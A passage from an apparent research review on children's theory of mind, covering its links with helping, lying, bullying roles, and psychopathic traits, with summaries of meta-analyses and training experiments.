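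Khalili, Bosacki and Talwar (2023), in *The moderating role of spirituality and gender*, found that the link between mentalizing and helping among Canadian and Iranian 10- to 12-year-olds varied with gender, culture and spirituality. But they used the Eyes test, and they could analyze only 78 of their 150 Iranian participants. Imuta and colleagues found similar links in boys and girls across thousands of children, and that finding deserves more weight than any of these group differences.

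### Experiments with training and prompting

Training can improve children's mentalizing. *Training children's theory of mind* (2016) pooled 45 controlled studies of 1,529 children, with an average age of about five. Training raised mentalizing scores by 0.75 standard deviations, which puts the average trained child above about 77% of untrained ones. *Mentalization-based interventions in schools for enhancing socio-emotional competencies and positive behaviour* describes a four-session course for eight- and nine-year-olds that had an effect of similar size, and the children were still ahead two months later. But these gains are in test scores, and a child can get better at explaining stories without becoming more helpful.

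Holopainen, de Veld and colleagues (2018), in *Does Theory of Mind Training Enhance Empathy in Autism?*, used data from a randomized trial with 135 autistic children aged 8 to 13, and observed how the children behaved in response to other people's feelings. Those who took a mentalizing course improved more than those on a waiting list. The waiting-list children had no course, so the extra time with a trainer may have produced some of the improvement. The result also may not hold for children who already mentalize well.

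McLoughlin and Over used a stricter comparison. They showed 96 five- and six-year-olds a picture book about children who had recently moved to Britain from a distant country. They asked half the children what the characters were thinking and feeling, and the others where the characters were and what they were doing. Each child then received five stickers and heard about another child whose stickers had been stolen. Children who had talked about thoughts and feelings shared more than the others if the victim belonged to the immigrant group, but not if the victim came from their own town. A second study produced the same pattern.

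All the participants had talked about the immigrant children, so attention alone can't explain the result. But eight pictures are unlikely to have made anyone better at reading minds. The questions probably prompted children to apply an ability they already had to people whose minds they tended to overlook, which is closer to what Keysers and Gazzola call propensity. The children didn't rate another victim from the group as any sadder, so they may not have become more aware of distress either. And prompting doesn't always increase generosity. In another experiment, children who considered their partner's perspective before dividing things up shared less than children who considered their own perspective.

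This is good evidence that thinking about a neglected group's minds can make children more generous to its members for a few minutes. The evidence that greater mentalizing skill makes children more helpful is much weaker. A better trial would teach some children to mentalize and others something equally engaging. Observers who didn't know which course each child took would then count helpful acts over several weeks. They should also count lies, because mentalizing training has led children to start deceiving people.

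## How learning about other minds enables children to lie

Suppose Maya has hidden the last cookie in a blue tin, and Leo asks her where it is. To lie well, she has to realize that Leo doesn't know what she knows. She also has to understand that he can believe something untrue and will act on it, so that if she says "the red tin", he will look there instead of in the blue one. The Sally task tests the same understanding, but here Maya creates the false belief herself. She then has to keep talking as if she believed what she said. If Leo finds the red tin empty and she warns him not to touch the blue one, she gives herself away.

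Psychologists use the term semantic leakage control for the skill of keeping later statements consistent with a lie. In a common test, an adult leaves a child alone with a hidden toy and later asks whether the child peeked. A child who peeked and denies it may then name the toy when the adult asks what it could be. Avoiding this slip takes second-order reasoning, because the child has to consider what the adult thinks the child knows. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* cites research on preschoolers in which first-order false-belief understanding predicted lying, and second-order understanding predicted how well children avoided such slips.

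Lying takes self-control too, because the truth tends to come to mind first. Psychologists treat this self-control as part of executive function, the mental processes people use to hold back impulses, keep information in mind and switch between rules.

### How strong the link is

Lee and Imuta (2021), in *Lying and Theory of Mind*, combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14 and found a correlation of .23 between mentalizing and lying. Imuta and other colleagues had found a similar correlation, .19, between mentalizing and helping. Children who read minds well therefore tend to be slightly more helpful and also slightly more willing or better able to lie.

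The studies measured whether children understood lies, lied when a researcher prompted them to, lied spontaneously, and could keep a lie going. Mentalizing correlated most strongly with keeping a lie going and most weakly with lying spontaneously. This suggests that mentalizing has more to do with how well children lie than with whether they choose to. The correlation was about the same for selfish lies as for kind ones, which is hard to explain if mentalizing makes children selfish.

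*Theory of mind, executive function, and lying in children* (Sai, Shang and colleagues, 2021) reports a smaller correlation of .17 between theory of mind and lying, based on 47 papers with 5,099 participants aged 2 to 19. Lee and Imuta's figure may be a little higher because it includes tests of whether children understand lies, which are close to mentalizing tests themselves. Sai and colleagues found a correlation of .13 between executive function and lying. Executive function was more closely related to keeping up a lie than to telling one. Neither ability accounts for more than about 3% of the variation in lying, so other factors must explain most of the difference between children who lie and those who don't.

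### Teaching three-year-olds about false beliefs

*Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (Ding, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether reasoning about other minds causes children to lie. The researchers used a hide-and-seek game in which a child hides a candy under one of two cups while an experimenter closes her eyes. The experimenter then asks where the candy is and always picks the cup the child points to, so the child can win the candy only by lying.

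The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* reports that each child chose a favorite sticker and could keep it only by winning ten candies. The researchers selected the 42 children, aged about three, who told the truth in all ten rounds. These children wanted to win. Jefferson Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015) reports that they were dismayed each time the experimenter took the candy, yet they still told her where the next one was.

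The researchers randomly assigned the 42 children to one of two courses, each with six sessions, one every other day. One course taught them about mental states. In a typical exercise, a child saw a pencil box, guessed that it held pencils and found something else in it. The child then had to say what someone who hadn't looked inside would think it held. The other course covered quantities and other physical concepts.

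When the children played hide-and-seek again, those who had learned about minds lied in about 6 of 10 rounds and the others lied in fewer than 2, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The trained children still lied more than the others a month later.

This experiment is the most direct evidence that better mentalizing can lead to more deception. The sample was small, but the difference was large, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the trained children were more inclined to lie from the start. The experiment doesn't show which part of the course was responsible. The control group also went from no lies to one or two in ten rounds, and both groups lied more and more over six days of retesting. Children can apparently learn to point to the wrong cup just by losing often enough, so the course may have taught them sooner what most of them would soon have learned on their own.

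The course could also have made the children more willing to lie, because an adult tricked them with a pencil box that had no pencils in it. In an experiment reported in *Follow the liar*, school-age children were more likely to peek at a forbidden toy, and to lie about it, if an adult had lied to them first. But those children were older, and a misleading box is a milder deception than a lie. The course more likely taught the three-year-olds something they could use to get the candy.

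### Which comes first?

Practice at lying might also improve children's understanding of other minds. In 2018 Ding's group spent four days teaching children to deceive in the hide-and-seek game, and the children's false-belief scores rose. *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children* (Wang, Gao and Shao, 2024) notes that the researchers tested these children only on the day after the training ended. The gain might therefore have been a brief effect of practice in taking somebody else's perspective.

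To examine the question, Wang and colleagues followed 104 Chinese preschoolers, and Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) followed 97 in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*. Both teams measured lies told to win something. An earlier study by Talwar, Lavoie and Crossman (2019) measured these too, along with kind lies and lies to cover up misbehavior.

| Study | Average age at first test | Timing of tests | Did earlier mentalizing predict later lying? |
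|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 4 years 6 months | Three tests, four months apart | Yes, false-belief understanding did |
| Zhao and colleagues | 3 years 10 months | Three tests, four months apart | Understanding of other people's desires did; false-belief understanding did not |
| Talwar and colleagues | 4 years 8 months | Two tests, two years apart | No |

In Wang and colleagues' study, children who scored one standard deviation higher on false-belief tasks told nearly one more lie in ten rounds four months later, after adjusting for earlier lying, age, gender, family background, verbal ability and self-control. Earlier lying did not predict later false-belief scores. Wang and colleagues call the link causal, which is too strong for a study without random assignment, since parents who talk a lot about thoughts might affect both false-belief understanding and lying. Mentalizing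 also had no significant correlation with lying on the same day, which is puzzling. Perhaps children need some months to put a new understanding to use.

Zhao and colleagues found that false-belief understanding did not predict later lying. They point out that the children in their study were young and few passed the false-belief test. At the first session only 10% passed, yet the average child lied in 4.55 of 10 rounds. Even if every child who passed had lied in every round, they would account for only about one of those 4.55 lies, so most of the lies came from children who failed the test.

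This casts some doubt on the claim that lying requires an understanding of false beliefs. Some of these children may have understood only that the experimenter wanted the sticker and hadn't seen where it was. Others may have noticed that they won stickers by pointing to the empty cup, without knowing why. Understanding false beliefs probably makes the trick easier to discover, as Ding's experiment suggests, and easier to use in a new situation. Zhao and colleagues cite another study in which children with better mentalizing and executive function learned to deceive faster.

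Their positive finding, that understanding other people's desires predicted more lying four months later, is weaker than it looks. At the first session, 91% of the children passed the desire task, so the result depends on the behavior of the roughly nine who failed.

The two-year gap between tests explains the result from Talwar's team better than the children's age does. A four-year-old who is slow to understand false beliefs has usually caught up by six, so an early advantage could affect lying for some months and have no effect two years later. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that the children were already old enough that nearly all of them could lie, so differences in ability no longer mattered. But Wang and colleagues' children were only about two months younger, and their false-belief understanding did predict lying.

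### Lies told for someone else

*Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether mentalizing training also leads to polite lies. Each child first ranked possible gifts with one researcher, from comic books and snacks down to a garbage bag and a piece of crumpled paper. A second researcher later gave the child one of the worst gifts, said she had chosen it personally, and asked whether the child liked it. The first researcher then returned and asked the same question. Children scored one point for a polite lie if they claimed to like the gift when the giver asked but not when the first researcher did, and another point for a plausible cover story.

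Gao and colleagues recruited 115 children and excluded 35 who told the polite lie at the start. After some others dropped out, 66 nine- and ten-year-olds remained. Once a week for four weeks, 32 of them discussed stories like Happé's, in which the characters misunderstand, bluff or persuade each other. The other 34 read stories about physical events.

| | Trained group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
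| Story test before training (out of 8) | 3.88 | 3.88 |
| Story test two weeks after training | 6.47 | 3.52 |
| Story test six months after training | 3.81 | 4.12 |
| Polite lies before training (out of 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Polite lies two weeks after training | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Polite lies six months after training | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The training clearly had some effect, but it probably didn't give these children a lasting ability. Many children tell polite lies by the age of three or four, so most nine-year-olds presumably can. The trained group's story scores also fell back to their starting level, and children don't normally lose an understanding of other minds in six months. The lessons may have taught them how to answer this kind of question and, for a few weeks, made them think about other people's thoughts more often. If so, the lessons changed what Keysers and Gazzola call propensity more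 than ability.

The lessons further complicate the result because the trained children practiced influencing people as well as understanding them. After each story, the teacher asked what a character could do or say to change another character's mind. Gao and colleagues left out a story about a white lie because it was too similar to the gift test, but they kept one in which a girl gets a friend off a swing by telling him his mother wants him home. In addition, one student teacher taught all the trained children together and another taught the control group, so the teachers may account for some of the difference.

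Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, allowed a closer comparison with Ding's experiment by changing who got the prize. They had 109 Chinese children aged three to five play the same hide-and-seek game, but each child played on behalf of another child who couldn't come. Three-year-olds lied in 1.66 of 10 rounds on average, four-year-olds in 4.97 and five-year-olds in 6.70. Among children of the same age, those who understood false beliefs lied more (*r* = .27), as did those who were better at saying how characters in stories felt (*r* = .29). These correlations appear to come from only about 70 of the children. Some children may also have lied more because they liked winning than to help the absent child. Two earlier studies, in which children could lie to get a sticker for an adult, found no link between lying and understanding false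 beliefs.

Still, the same kind of understanding goes with lying for oneself and lying for somebody else. In Ding's experiment, the three-year-olds wanted the candy as much before the course as after it, so the course most likely gave them a way to get it. In Gao's, the course led children to lie to spare a stranger's feelings, though they had nothing to gain. If mentalizing simply made children selfish or kind, it should not have led to both kinds of lie. It seems more likely that children use what they understand for whatever purpose the situation offers.

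However, the comparison is between different children of different ages, and the children in Ding's experiment had no chance to use the new skill kindly. Caring about people may not be enough to make children tell polite lies either. Gao and colleagues cite a training study in which children became more empathetic but did not tell more polite lies, perhaps because a child can feel sorry for the giver without working out what would make her feel better.

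### Does winning a sticker make a child manipulative?

Someone could object that lying in a guessing game is a legitimate move, like bluffing in poker. The experimenter plays against the child, asks a question that no sensible player would answer honestly, and isn't harmed by the lie. Lying in these games is also too common to be a sign of bad character. By the second test, the preschoolers in Wang and colleagues' study lied in 7 of 10 rounds on average. Manipulativeness is a lasting trait, and a child who tricks an adult to win a sticker may never lie to a friend.

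Wang and colleagues argue that lies of this kind may reflect a stable trait linked to persistent antisocial behavior. They cite Talwar's team, who found that children who lied to win something at four tended to do so again at six, but found no such pattern for lies to cover up misbehavior. But in Wang and colleagues' own data, lying at the first test correlated only .23 with lying eight months later, so we can't learn much about a child's character from this game.

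So the objection is right that, as far as we know, Ding's course didn't make anyone manipulative. But it did teach children to make someone believe something false and benefit from it, which manipulators need to be able to do. Whether manipulative adults are unusually good at this is a separate question.

Children who know how to lie don't necessarily approve of every lie. In *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior*, four- and five-year-olds judged untruths more favorably when everyone benefited than when only the speaker did, and they more often expected to tell the mutually beneficial kind themselves.

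Better mind readers don't seem to be more dishonest in general, either. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* cites a study in which preschoolers with higher mentalizing scores cheated less in a guessing game, although other research has linked more basic mentalizing skills to more cheating. A child can peek at a hidden toy without understanding anyone's mind, but needs some understanding to foresee that an adult will come back and ask about it.

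## Whether children who bully are skilled mind readers

Bullying is repeated aggression against someone who finds it hard to fight back. It can be physical, verbal or relational. Relational bullying damages a child's friendships or standing, for example by spreading rumors or getting others to exclude the child. This kind of bullying seems to require some understanding of people, since the bully has to predict how the victim and the rest of the class will react. Psychologists have argued since the 1990s about whether children who bully understand people better or worse than their classmates do.

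### The two accounts

Nicki Crick and Kenneth Dodge proposed an influential model of aggressive behavior in 1994. As Guy, Lee and Wolke summarize it in *Differences in the early stages of social information processing for adolescents involved in bullying*, a child takes in social cues, interprets them, settles on a goal, thinks of possible responses, weighs them and acts on one. A mistake at an early step affects all the later ones. Suppose Leo accidentally knocks over Dan's drink. If Dan misses Leo's startled expression, or decides it is fake, he will probably want revenge. Psychologists call the tendency to see hostility in ambiguous behavior hostile attribution bias, and many studies have found it in aggressive children. Critics call this the social-skills-deficit account of bullying because it treats bullies as children who keep misreading others.

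Sutton, Smith and Swettenham (1999) argued in *Bullying and 'Theory of Mind'* that some bullies need good mentalizing to organize other children, hurt a victim in subtle ways and avoid getting caught. They objected to portraying the bully as an "oafish" figure with little understanding of others. Suppose Nina knows that Leo is ashamed of reading slowly. She gets her friends to sigh whenever he reads aloud, too quietly for the teacher to notice. Nina has to know what will hurt Leo, what her friends will find funny and what the teacher will overlook. This skilled-manipulator account was a claim about only some bullies, and Sutton and colleagues expected the skill to be most useful to ringleaders and in indirect bullying.

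The same three researchers tested this in 1999 by asking 193 children aged 7 to 10 what characters in stories believed and felt. Ringleaders scored higher than victims, followers (children who help or encourage the bully), and defenders (children who take the victim's side). This is hard to explain if bullies are poor at reading others. But the study didn't report an advantage over children who stayed out of the bullying, so it doesn't establish that ringleaders read minds better than uninvolved children.

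Crick and Dodge replied that year, and Sutton's group answered them. Arsenio and Lemerise (2001) reviewed the exchange in *Varieties of Childhood Bullying* and found it partly unresolved because the two sides had not settled what social competence is, or whether it includes a person's values. Nina is highly competent if competence means getting what one wants from people, but not if it also means wanting something decent, however well she understands Leo. A test of mentalizing can help establish whether bullies are usually more like Dan or more like Nina, but it can't decide between these definitions. Arsenio and Lemerise also distinguished hot-headed bullying from the cold-blooded kind, which suggests that both types of bully exist and that each side had described one of them.

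### Younger and older children

In a doctoral thesis called *The Nature of Bullying in Early Childhood*, Monks (2000) tested for the ringleaders' advantage in 104 London children aged four to six and didn't find it. The bullies were physically strong and unpopular, but no better at mentalizing than the other children.

This counts against the idea that bullies in general read minds well, but it hardly tests the claim about ringleaders. When Monks asked the children who did what, they could name bullies, victims and defenders, but not the supporting roles that researchers find in older classes, and a ringleader needs followers. Preschool bullying is also mostly physical, as Zhou, Deng and colleagues (2024) note in *Theory of Mind and physical bullying in preschool children*, and a five-year-old who takes toys by force has little need to know what anyone thinks.

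Guy and colleagues screened 2,782 teenagers at five British secondary schools for bullying, using reports from the pupils and their classmates, and then tested 723 of them. These pupils named the emotions in photographs of eyes and chose explanations for ambiguous scenes, such as boys laughing near another boy. Bullying was unrelated to performance on either task, but victims chose hostile explanations more often than others.

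Both measures were weak. The first used only eight items from the children's version of the Eyes test, and the second had a reliability of .56, so a small difference between bullies and other pupils could easily have gone unnoticed. The second measure did detect a difference among victims, but it is less clear whether they were misreading anything, because someone whose classmates have often laughed at them has reason to suspect that the boys in the photograph are laughing at somebody.

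Children who both bully and get bullied, known as bully-victims, might fit the deficit account better than other bullies. *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully-victims* describes the evidence as inconsistent. In one study, bully-victims aged seven and eight were worse at reading minds than children who only bullied, and in another they blamed hypothetical classmates more. But a study of 13- and 14-year-olds found that both groups expected hostility.

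### Twins followed from five to twelve

Most of this research measured mentalizing and bullying at about the same time. Shakoor, Jaffee and colleagues (2012), in *A prospective longitudinal study of children's theory of mind and adolescent involvement in bullying*, instead followed 2,232 British twins for seven years. At five, the children took eight tasks of increasing difficulty. Four required recognizing a false belief, and four were harder, for example asking how a character would feel because of a mistaken belief. Children got credit only if they also showed that they had followed the story. The average score was 4.5 out of 12, so the test was not too easy.

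When the twins were 12, the researchers asked them and their mothers whether the twins had been bullied, and asked mothers and teachers whether the twins had bullied others. The *d* in the table is the gap between each group and uninvolved children, in standard deviations.

| Role at 12 | Number of children | Average mentalizing score at 5 | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not involved | 971 | 5.06 | – |
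| Victim only | 704 | 4.22 | 0.26 |
| Bully only | 167 | 4.24 | 0.25 |
| Bully-victim | 304 | 3.64 | 0.44 |

Future bullies had therefore scored slightly worse than uninvolved children. With a *d* of 0.25, the average future bully scored lower than about 60% of uninvolved children. The links for victims and bully-victims remained after the researchers adjusted for IQ, early behavior problems and earlier bullying, and also after they adjusted separately for family circumstances. The link for bullies did not, and Shakoor and colleagues conclude that poverty and maltreatment account for it.

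This conclusion is stronger than the figures justify. Before adjustment, each extra point on the mentalizing test was associated with about 7% lower odds of being a bully rather than uninvolved. After adjustment for family factors, the figure was 4%, with a margin of error from 10% lower to 1% higher. For bully-victims, it fell from 12% to 7%, so family circumstances weakened both links by roughly the same proportion. The link for bullies was smaller to begin with and was based on only 167 children, which may be why it alone stopped being statistically significant. Some children who are slow to understand other minds may be slightly more likely to become bullies, but the study gives no sign that future bullies are better than other children at this.

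The study could easily have missed children like Nina, though. Mothers and teachers decided who counted as a bully, and the skilled-manipulator account says that skilled bullies avoid detection. Thériault-Couture, Agnew-Blais and colleagues analyzed the same twins in *Trajectories of Childhood Bullying Behaviors and Conduct Problems* and found that mothers' and teachers' ratings of a child's bullying correlated only .17 to .26, so adults evidently don't all see the same behavior. Shakoor and colleagues also didn't separate ringleaders from followers or relational from physical bullying, and they acknowledge that skill may matter more for ringleaders. They measured skill only at age five, and a child who lagged then could have caught up long before 12.

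Thériault-Couture and colleagues grouped the twins by how their bullying changed between ages 5 and 12. Low mentalizing at age 5 was associated with more bullying, but not after they adjusted for IQ and executive function. It still predicted other conduct problems, such as lying and temper tantrums. They suggest that children who bully may understand their classmates' minds correctly and hurt them anyway. That may be so, but IQ and mentalizing are correlated (Shakoor and colleagues report .44), so adjusting for IQ can hide a small effect of mentalizing.

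### The combined evidence

The largest test of the two accounts is Imuta and colleagues' 2022 meta-analysis of 128 studies of bullying among 3- to 18-year-olds. It includes unpublished work, and its checks showed little sign that missing studies had inflated the results. All the studies measured theory of mind with performance tasks and empathy with questionnaires.

| | Bullying | Following a bully | Defending a victim |
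|---|---|---|---|
| Affective theory of mind | −.04 | .07 | .26 |
| Cognitive theory of mind | −.003 | .08 | .24 |
| Affective empathy | −.18 | −.22 | .26 |
| Cognitive empathy | −.14 | −.11 | .18 |

Children who bully are, on average, about as good as others at working out what people think and feel. For all performance tasks together, the correlation with bullying was .01, with a margin of error from −.08 to .09. None of the four theory-of-mind correlations for bullies and followers differed significantly from zero. On tasks that mixed thoughts and feelings, the correlation was .06 for bullying and .27 for defending. Easy tests are unlikely to explain the lack of a clear link with bullying, since the same kind of test showed one with defending.

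This evidence counts against the deficit account if the account means that bullies don't understand how they affect people. It leaves open the possibility that bullies are too quick to assume hostility, because the usual tasks don't measure that. Dan could explain why Sally looks in the basket and still believe that Leo spilled the drink on purpose. The meta-analysis also provides little evidence about bully-victims, the group with the lowest scores in Shakoor's study, because only 12 studies covered them and nearly all their results came from empathy questionnaires.

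The evidence counts against the skilled-manipulator account as a description of the typical bully. But Sutton and colleagues claimed only that some bullies are skilled, which is compatible with an average association of zero. Imuta and colleagues discuss earlier research suggesting that some adolescents bully to gain power and are both popular and socially astute, while others lash out at perceived threats and have slight social deficits. If a sample contained similar numbers of each, the two groups could cancel out in the average. There is also some evidence that children's empathy and their own experience of being bullied change how mentalizing relates to aggression.

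On this account, the skilled bullies should be the ringleaders, but few studies have examined ringleaders separately. Imuta and colleagues report separate results for followers, and these show no sign that ringleaders are better at reading minds. But 91 studies contributed results on bullying and only 21 on following, so many of the groups labelled "bullies" probably included both leaders and helpers.

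Relational bullying had about the same correlation with social understanding as physical bullying did (−.14 against −.15). But these figures combine empathy questionnaires with mentalizing tasks, so we can't tell from them whether children who spread rumors read minds better than children who hit. It may be hard to find enough children who do only one of these, since Monks cites studies in which direct and relational aggression correlated between .58 and .87.

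These studies measured how much children bully, not how effectively they do it, and a clumsy bully may bully as often as a clever one. Mentalizing is more closely related to how well children keep up a lie than to whether they lie spontaneously, and the same could be true of bullying. Nina's insight could make her much better at bullying Leo even if it doesn't make her more likely to do it. To test this, a study would have to measure how badly victims suffer, how many classmates join in and how often teachers find out.

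### Do bullies care less?

Imuta and colleagues conclude that bullies can take other people's perspectives but lack the motivation to do so, and that they care less about others' feelings. This fits the gap between tests and questionnaires in the table, since low self-ratings of cognitive empathy may reflect lack of interest more than lack of skill.

But these studies measured empathy only with questionnaires and mentalizing only with tasks, so we can't tell whether bullies really differ more in empathy than in mentalizing or whether questionnaires just produce larger correlations with bullying. Self-rated social understanding correlated −.16 with bullying, while task performance correlated .01. The correlation also depended on who reported the bullying. For all measures of social understanding combined, it was −.17 when children reported their own bullying, but only −.07, and not quite significant,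 when their classmates did.

Shared-rater bias could explain much of that difference, since a child who admits to bullying may also be more willing to admit to not caring. Imuta and colleagues mention this possibility, but they also suggest classmates' reports may reflect reputation more than behavior. Low empathy probably contributes to bullying, but the true link may be weaker than −.18. Researchers would need to measure empathy without questionnaires to find out.

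### Defenders

The link between mentalizing and defending is easier to interpret because tests and questionnaires both give an average correlation of .25. This is at least as strong as the correlation of .19 between mentalizing and children's helpfulness in general. Defending can take some insight. If Maya wants to help Leo, she has to notice that the sighing is aimed at him and realize that a public speech about it would embarrass him further. She might do better to sit with him or persuade one of Nina's friends to stop.

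This finding doesn't fit easily with the 1999 study, in which defenders scored below ringleaders. The meta-analysis draws on many more children, so it is the better guide to defenders in general. The link may be partly indirect, though, because children who understand others well tend to be popular, and a popular child risks less by standing up to Nina.

The two accounts imply different lessons for schools. Teaching Dan to consider that Leo might have spilled the drink by accident could prevent a fight, but teaching Nina how Leo feels would tell her what she already knows. Imuta and colleagues recommend encouraging children who bully to care about others' feelings, and helping their classmates to understand victims and stand up for them. They also propose testing whether mentalizing training makes children more likely to defend victims, which the correlations alone can't establish.

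## Psychopathic traits and the ability to read minds

Nina, who knows what will hurt Leo and doesn't mind hurting him, resembles the popular picture of an adult psychopath as charming, perceptive and cold. The evidence that psychopaths are cold is stronger than the evidence that they are perceptive. People with stronger psychopathic traits do slightly worse than others on mentalizing tasks, but the gap is small enough that many of them still read minds well.

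### The four facets and how psychologists score them

Psychologists usually divide psychopathic traits into four facets. The interpersonal facet covers charm, grandiosity, lying and manipulation, and the affective facet covers shallow emotion, callousness and lack of remorse. The lifestyle facet covers impulsivity and irresponsibility, and the antisocial facet covers poor self-control and crime. Carla, the manager who spots nervous people and uses this in pay negotiations, might score fairly high on the interpersonal and affective facets and near zero on the other two.

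The standard clinical measure of psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. An interviewer rates a person from 0 to 2 on each of 20 items, and clinicians in the United States diagnose psychopathy at a total of 30 or more (Chang, Tillem and colleagues, 2021, *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*). About 1% of the general population and 15–25% of prisoners score that high. Someone can score zero on five items and still get the diagnosis, so two people who have it may not be very alike. Antisocial personality disorder is a broader diagnosis that depends mainly on conduct, and between half and two thirds of male prisoners meet its criteria, so most persistent offenders are not psychopaths.

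Psychopathic traits vary by degree, so researchers also study them by giving questionnaires to students and other volunteers. The Triarchic Psychopathy Measure, for example, has separate scales for boldness (fearlessness and social dominance), meanness (callousness and exploitation) and disinhibition (impulsivity). Researchers disagree about what psychopathy includes. Song and colleagues report that some critics regard crime as a result of psychopathy rather than a part of it, and that others doubt boldness is relevant.

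### The classic view and its early support

According to the classic view, psychopathic people understand what others think but don't share their distress. If Carla were psychopathic, she would know that Tom is afraid of losing his job but would not be troubled by his fear.

*Theory of Mind in the Psychopath* (Blair, 1996) compared 25 psychopathic prisoners with 25 other prisoners on Happé's Strange Stories. The groups did not differ, and the psychopathic prisoners did better than the most able autistic adults in Happé's research. Blair concluded that psychopaths have no deficit in theory of mind.

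*Theory of mind and psychopathy* (Richell, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) drew the same conclusion from the Eyes test. The study compared 19 psychopathic men with 18 other men, all from three institutions in the London area. The two groups scored similarly on a reasoning test, and the men could look up any word they didn't know. On the Eyes test, the psychopathic men averaged 23.9 out of 36 and the others 26.3, a difference that was not statistically significant.

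That result only weakly supports the classic view. The 2.4-point gap is about half a standard deviation, larger than the average deficit found in later research. With so few men, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about one point in the psychopathic group's favor to more than five points against it. Richell and colleagues interpreted their failure to establish a difference as evidence that there was none.

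Blair's study has the same problem. It also compared prisoners only with other prisoners, so it could not show whether both groups were worse than the general population at explaining the stories. This matters less for the Eyes test, because Richell's comparison group scored almost the same as ordinary adults had in earlier research.

The systematic review *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* summarizes a study of 110 adults that tested both halves of the classic view together. Stronger psychopathic traits were associated with less sharing of other people's emotions but not with worse perspective-taking, while autistic traits showed the reverse pattern. The sample was larger than Blair's or Richell's but still too small to rule out a slight deficit in perspective-taking with stronger psychopathic traits.

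### What 42 studies show together

Across 42 studies, Song and colleagues found that people with stronger psychopathic traits tended to do slightly worse on mentalizing tasks. The pooled correlation was −.126, with a margin of error from −.168 to −.083.

| Studies or measures included | Correlation | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All | −.126 | −.168 to −.083 |
| Tasks about thoughts, beliefs and intentions | −.146 | −.236 to −.056 |
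| Tasks about feelings | −.118 | −.163 to −.071 |
| Eyes test | −.134 | −.199 to −.070 |
| Tasks that meet both of Quesque and Rossetti's criteria | −.112 | −.179 to −.045 |
| Interpersonal and affective traits | −.130 | −.191 to −.069 |
| Lifestyle and antisocial traits | −.112 | −.192 to −.033 |
| Community samples | −.170 | −.218 to −.123 |
| Prison, forensic and psychiatric samples | −.107 | −.237 to .023 |

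Psychopathic traits were correlated with trouble reading both thoughts and feelings. The correlation was slightly larger for thoughts, but the difference was not significant. Some defenders of the classic view had expected psychopathic people to have trouble reading only feelings. The deficit is about the same on tasks that meet Quesque and Rossetti's criteria, so it does not depend on the Eyes test.

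The deficit was larger for interpersonal and affective traits than for lifestyle and antisocial ones, though the difference was very small, if statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the explanation that impulsive people don't concentrate on tests. If that fully explained the results, the lifestyle and antisocial traits should have had the stronger correlation.

Two years earlier, Chang and colleagues had reviewed many of the same studies one by one and reached a different conclusion. They judged that psychopathic people understand others' thoughts normally, because the studies had repeatedly found no deficit. But Song and colleagues calculated that the median study had only about a 22% chance of detecting a correlation as small as −.126. An 80% chance would require about 388 participants, and Blair had 50 and Richell 37. Since most studies are likely to miss a deficit that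 small, even many null results are weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

Song and colleagues included only published work, but they found little sign that this had inflated the correlation. Using a statistical method to estimate the results of missing studies would have made the deficit larger, at −.164. Results also varied between studies much more than chance would explain, which is a bigger concern, because some groups may have a larger deficit than average and others none. Differences in age, setting and type of task explained little of this variation.

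The evidence is less clear for prison, forensic and psychiatric samples, where severe psychopathy is most common, than for students who report being callous. The correlation in the prison, forensic and psychiatric samples was not statistically significant. Psychopathic prisoners may still have a deficit, because the margin of error includes both the figure for community samples and a very slight advantage.

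### How much of the classic view survives?

A correlation of −.126 means that psychopathic traits and mentalizing scores share about 1.6% of their variance. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 46% of people in the upper half for psychopathic traits would be better than average at mentalizing, compared with 54% of those in the lower half. Among people with stronger psychopathic traits than about 98% of the population, roughly 40% would be better than average.

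The classic view is nearly right if it means that most psychopathic people understand others well enough to know when they are hurting someone, but psychopathic people as a group do have some deficit. By comparison, Song and colleagues cite correlations of around .5 for the deficit in schizophrenia and .28 for depression, and few people would explain a depressed person's behavior by saying that they can't understand other minds. The meta-analysis covered only mentalizing tasks, so it did not test the other half of the classic view, that psychopathic people don't feel for others.

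There is less support for the popular belief that psychopaths are unusually good at reading people. If manipulation required exceptional insight, people with stronger interpersonal traits, which include manipulation, should score better. Song and colleagues suggest that psychopathic people may instead rely on assumptions about what others think, or on shallow flattery that can seem insincere. These studies didn't measure whether the manipulation worked, but it might often work without much insight. For example, a man who asks fifty strangers for money with the same hard-luck story needs only one of them to believe him, and he doesn't have to know beforehand which one will.

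Some people with strong psychopathic traits are presumably excellent mind readers, just as some people without them are. We can't tell from an average how much harm comes from the few people who have both the traits and the skill.

### A study in which meaner people did better

Gillespie and Abu-Akel (2025), in *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors*, found the opposite of what one would expect from the meta-analysis. They gave the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure and the MASC, the film test about four friends, to 92 adults, most of them young women. Each extra ten points on the meanness scale went with about two fewer errors, after adjusting for gender, estimated IQ and autistic traits, although the researchers had expected psychopathic traits to go with worse performance. The average participant made between ten and eleven errors in 45 questions. Boldness and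 disinhibition were not significantly associated with errors after the same adjustments.

Meaner participants made significantly fewer over-mentalizing errors. Gillespie and Abu-Akel suggest that callous people react less to emotional cues, which could keep them from overinterpreting. Suppose Tom frowns at his screen while Ruth and Carla are talking to him. Ruth, who worries about what he thinks of her, may decide that he is annoyed with her. Carla doesn't care whether he likes her, so she may correctly conclude that he is reading a difficult email.

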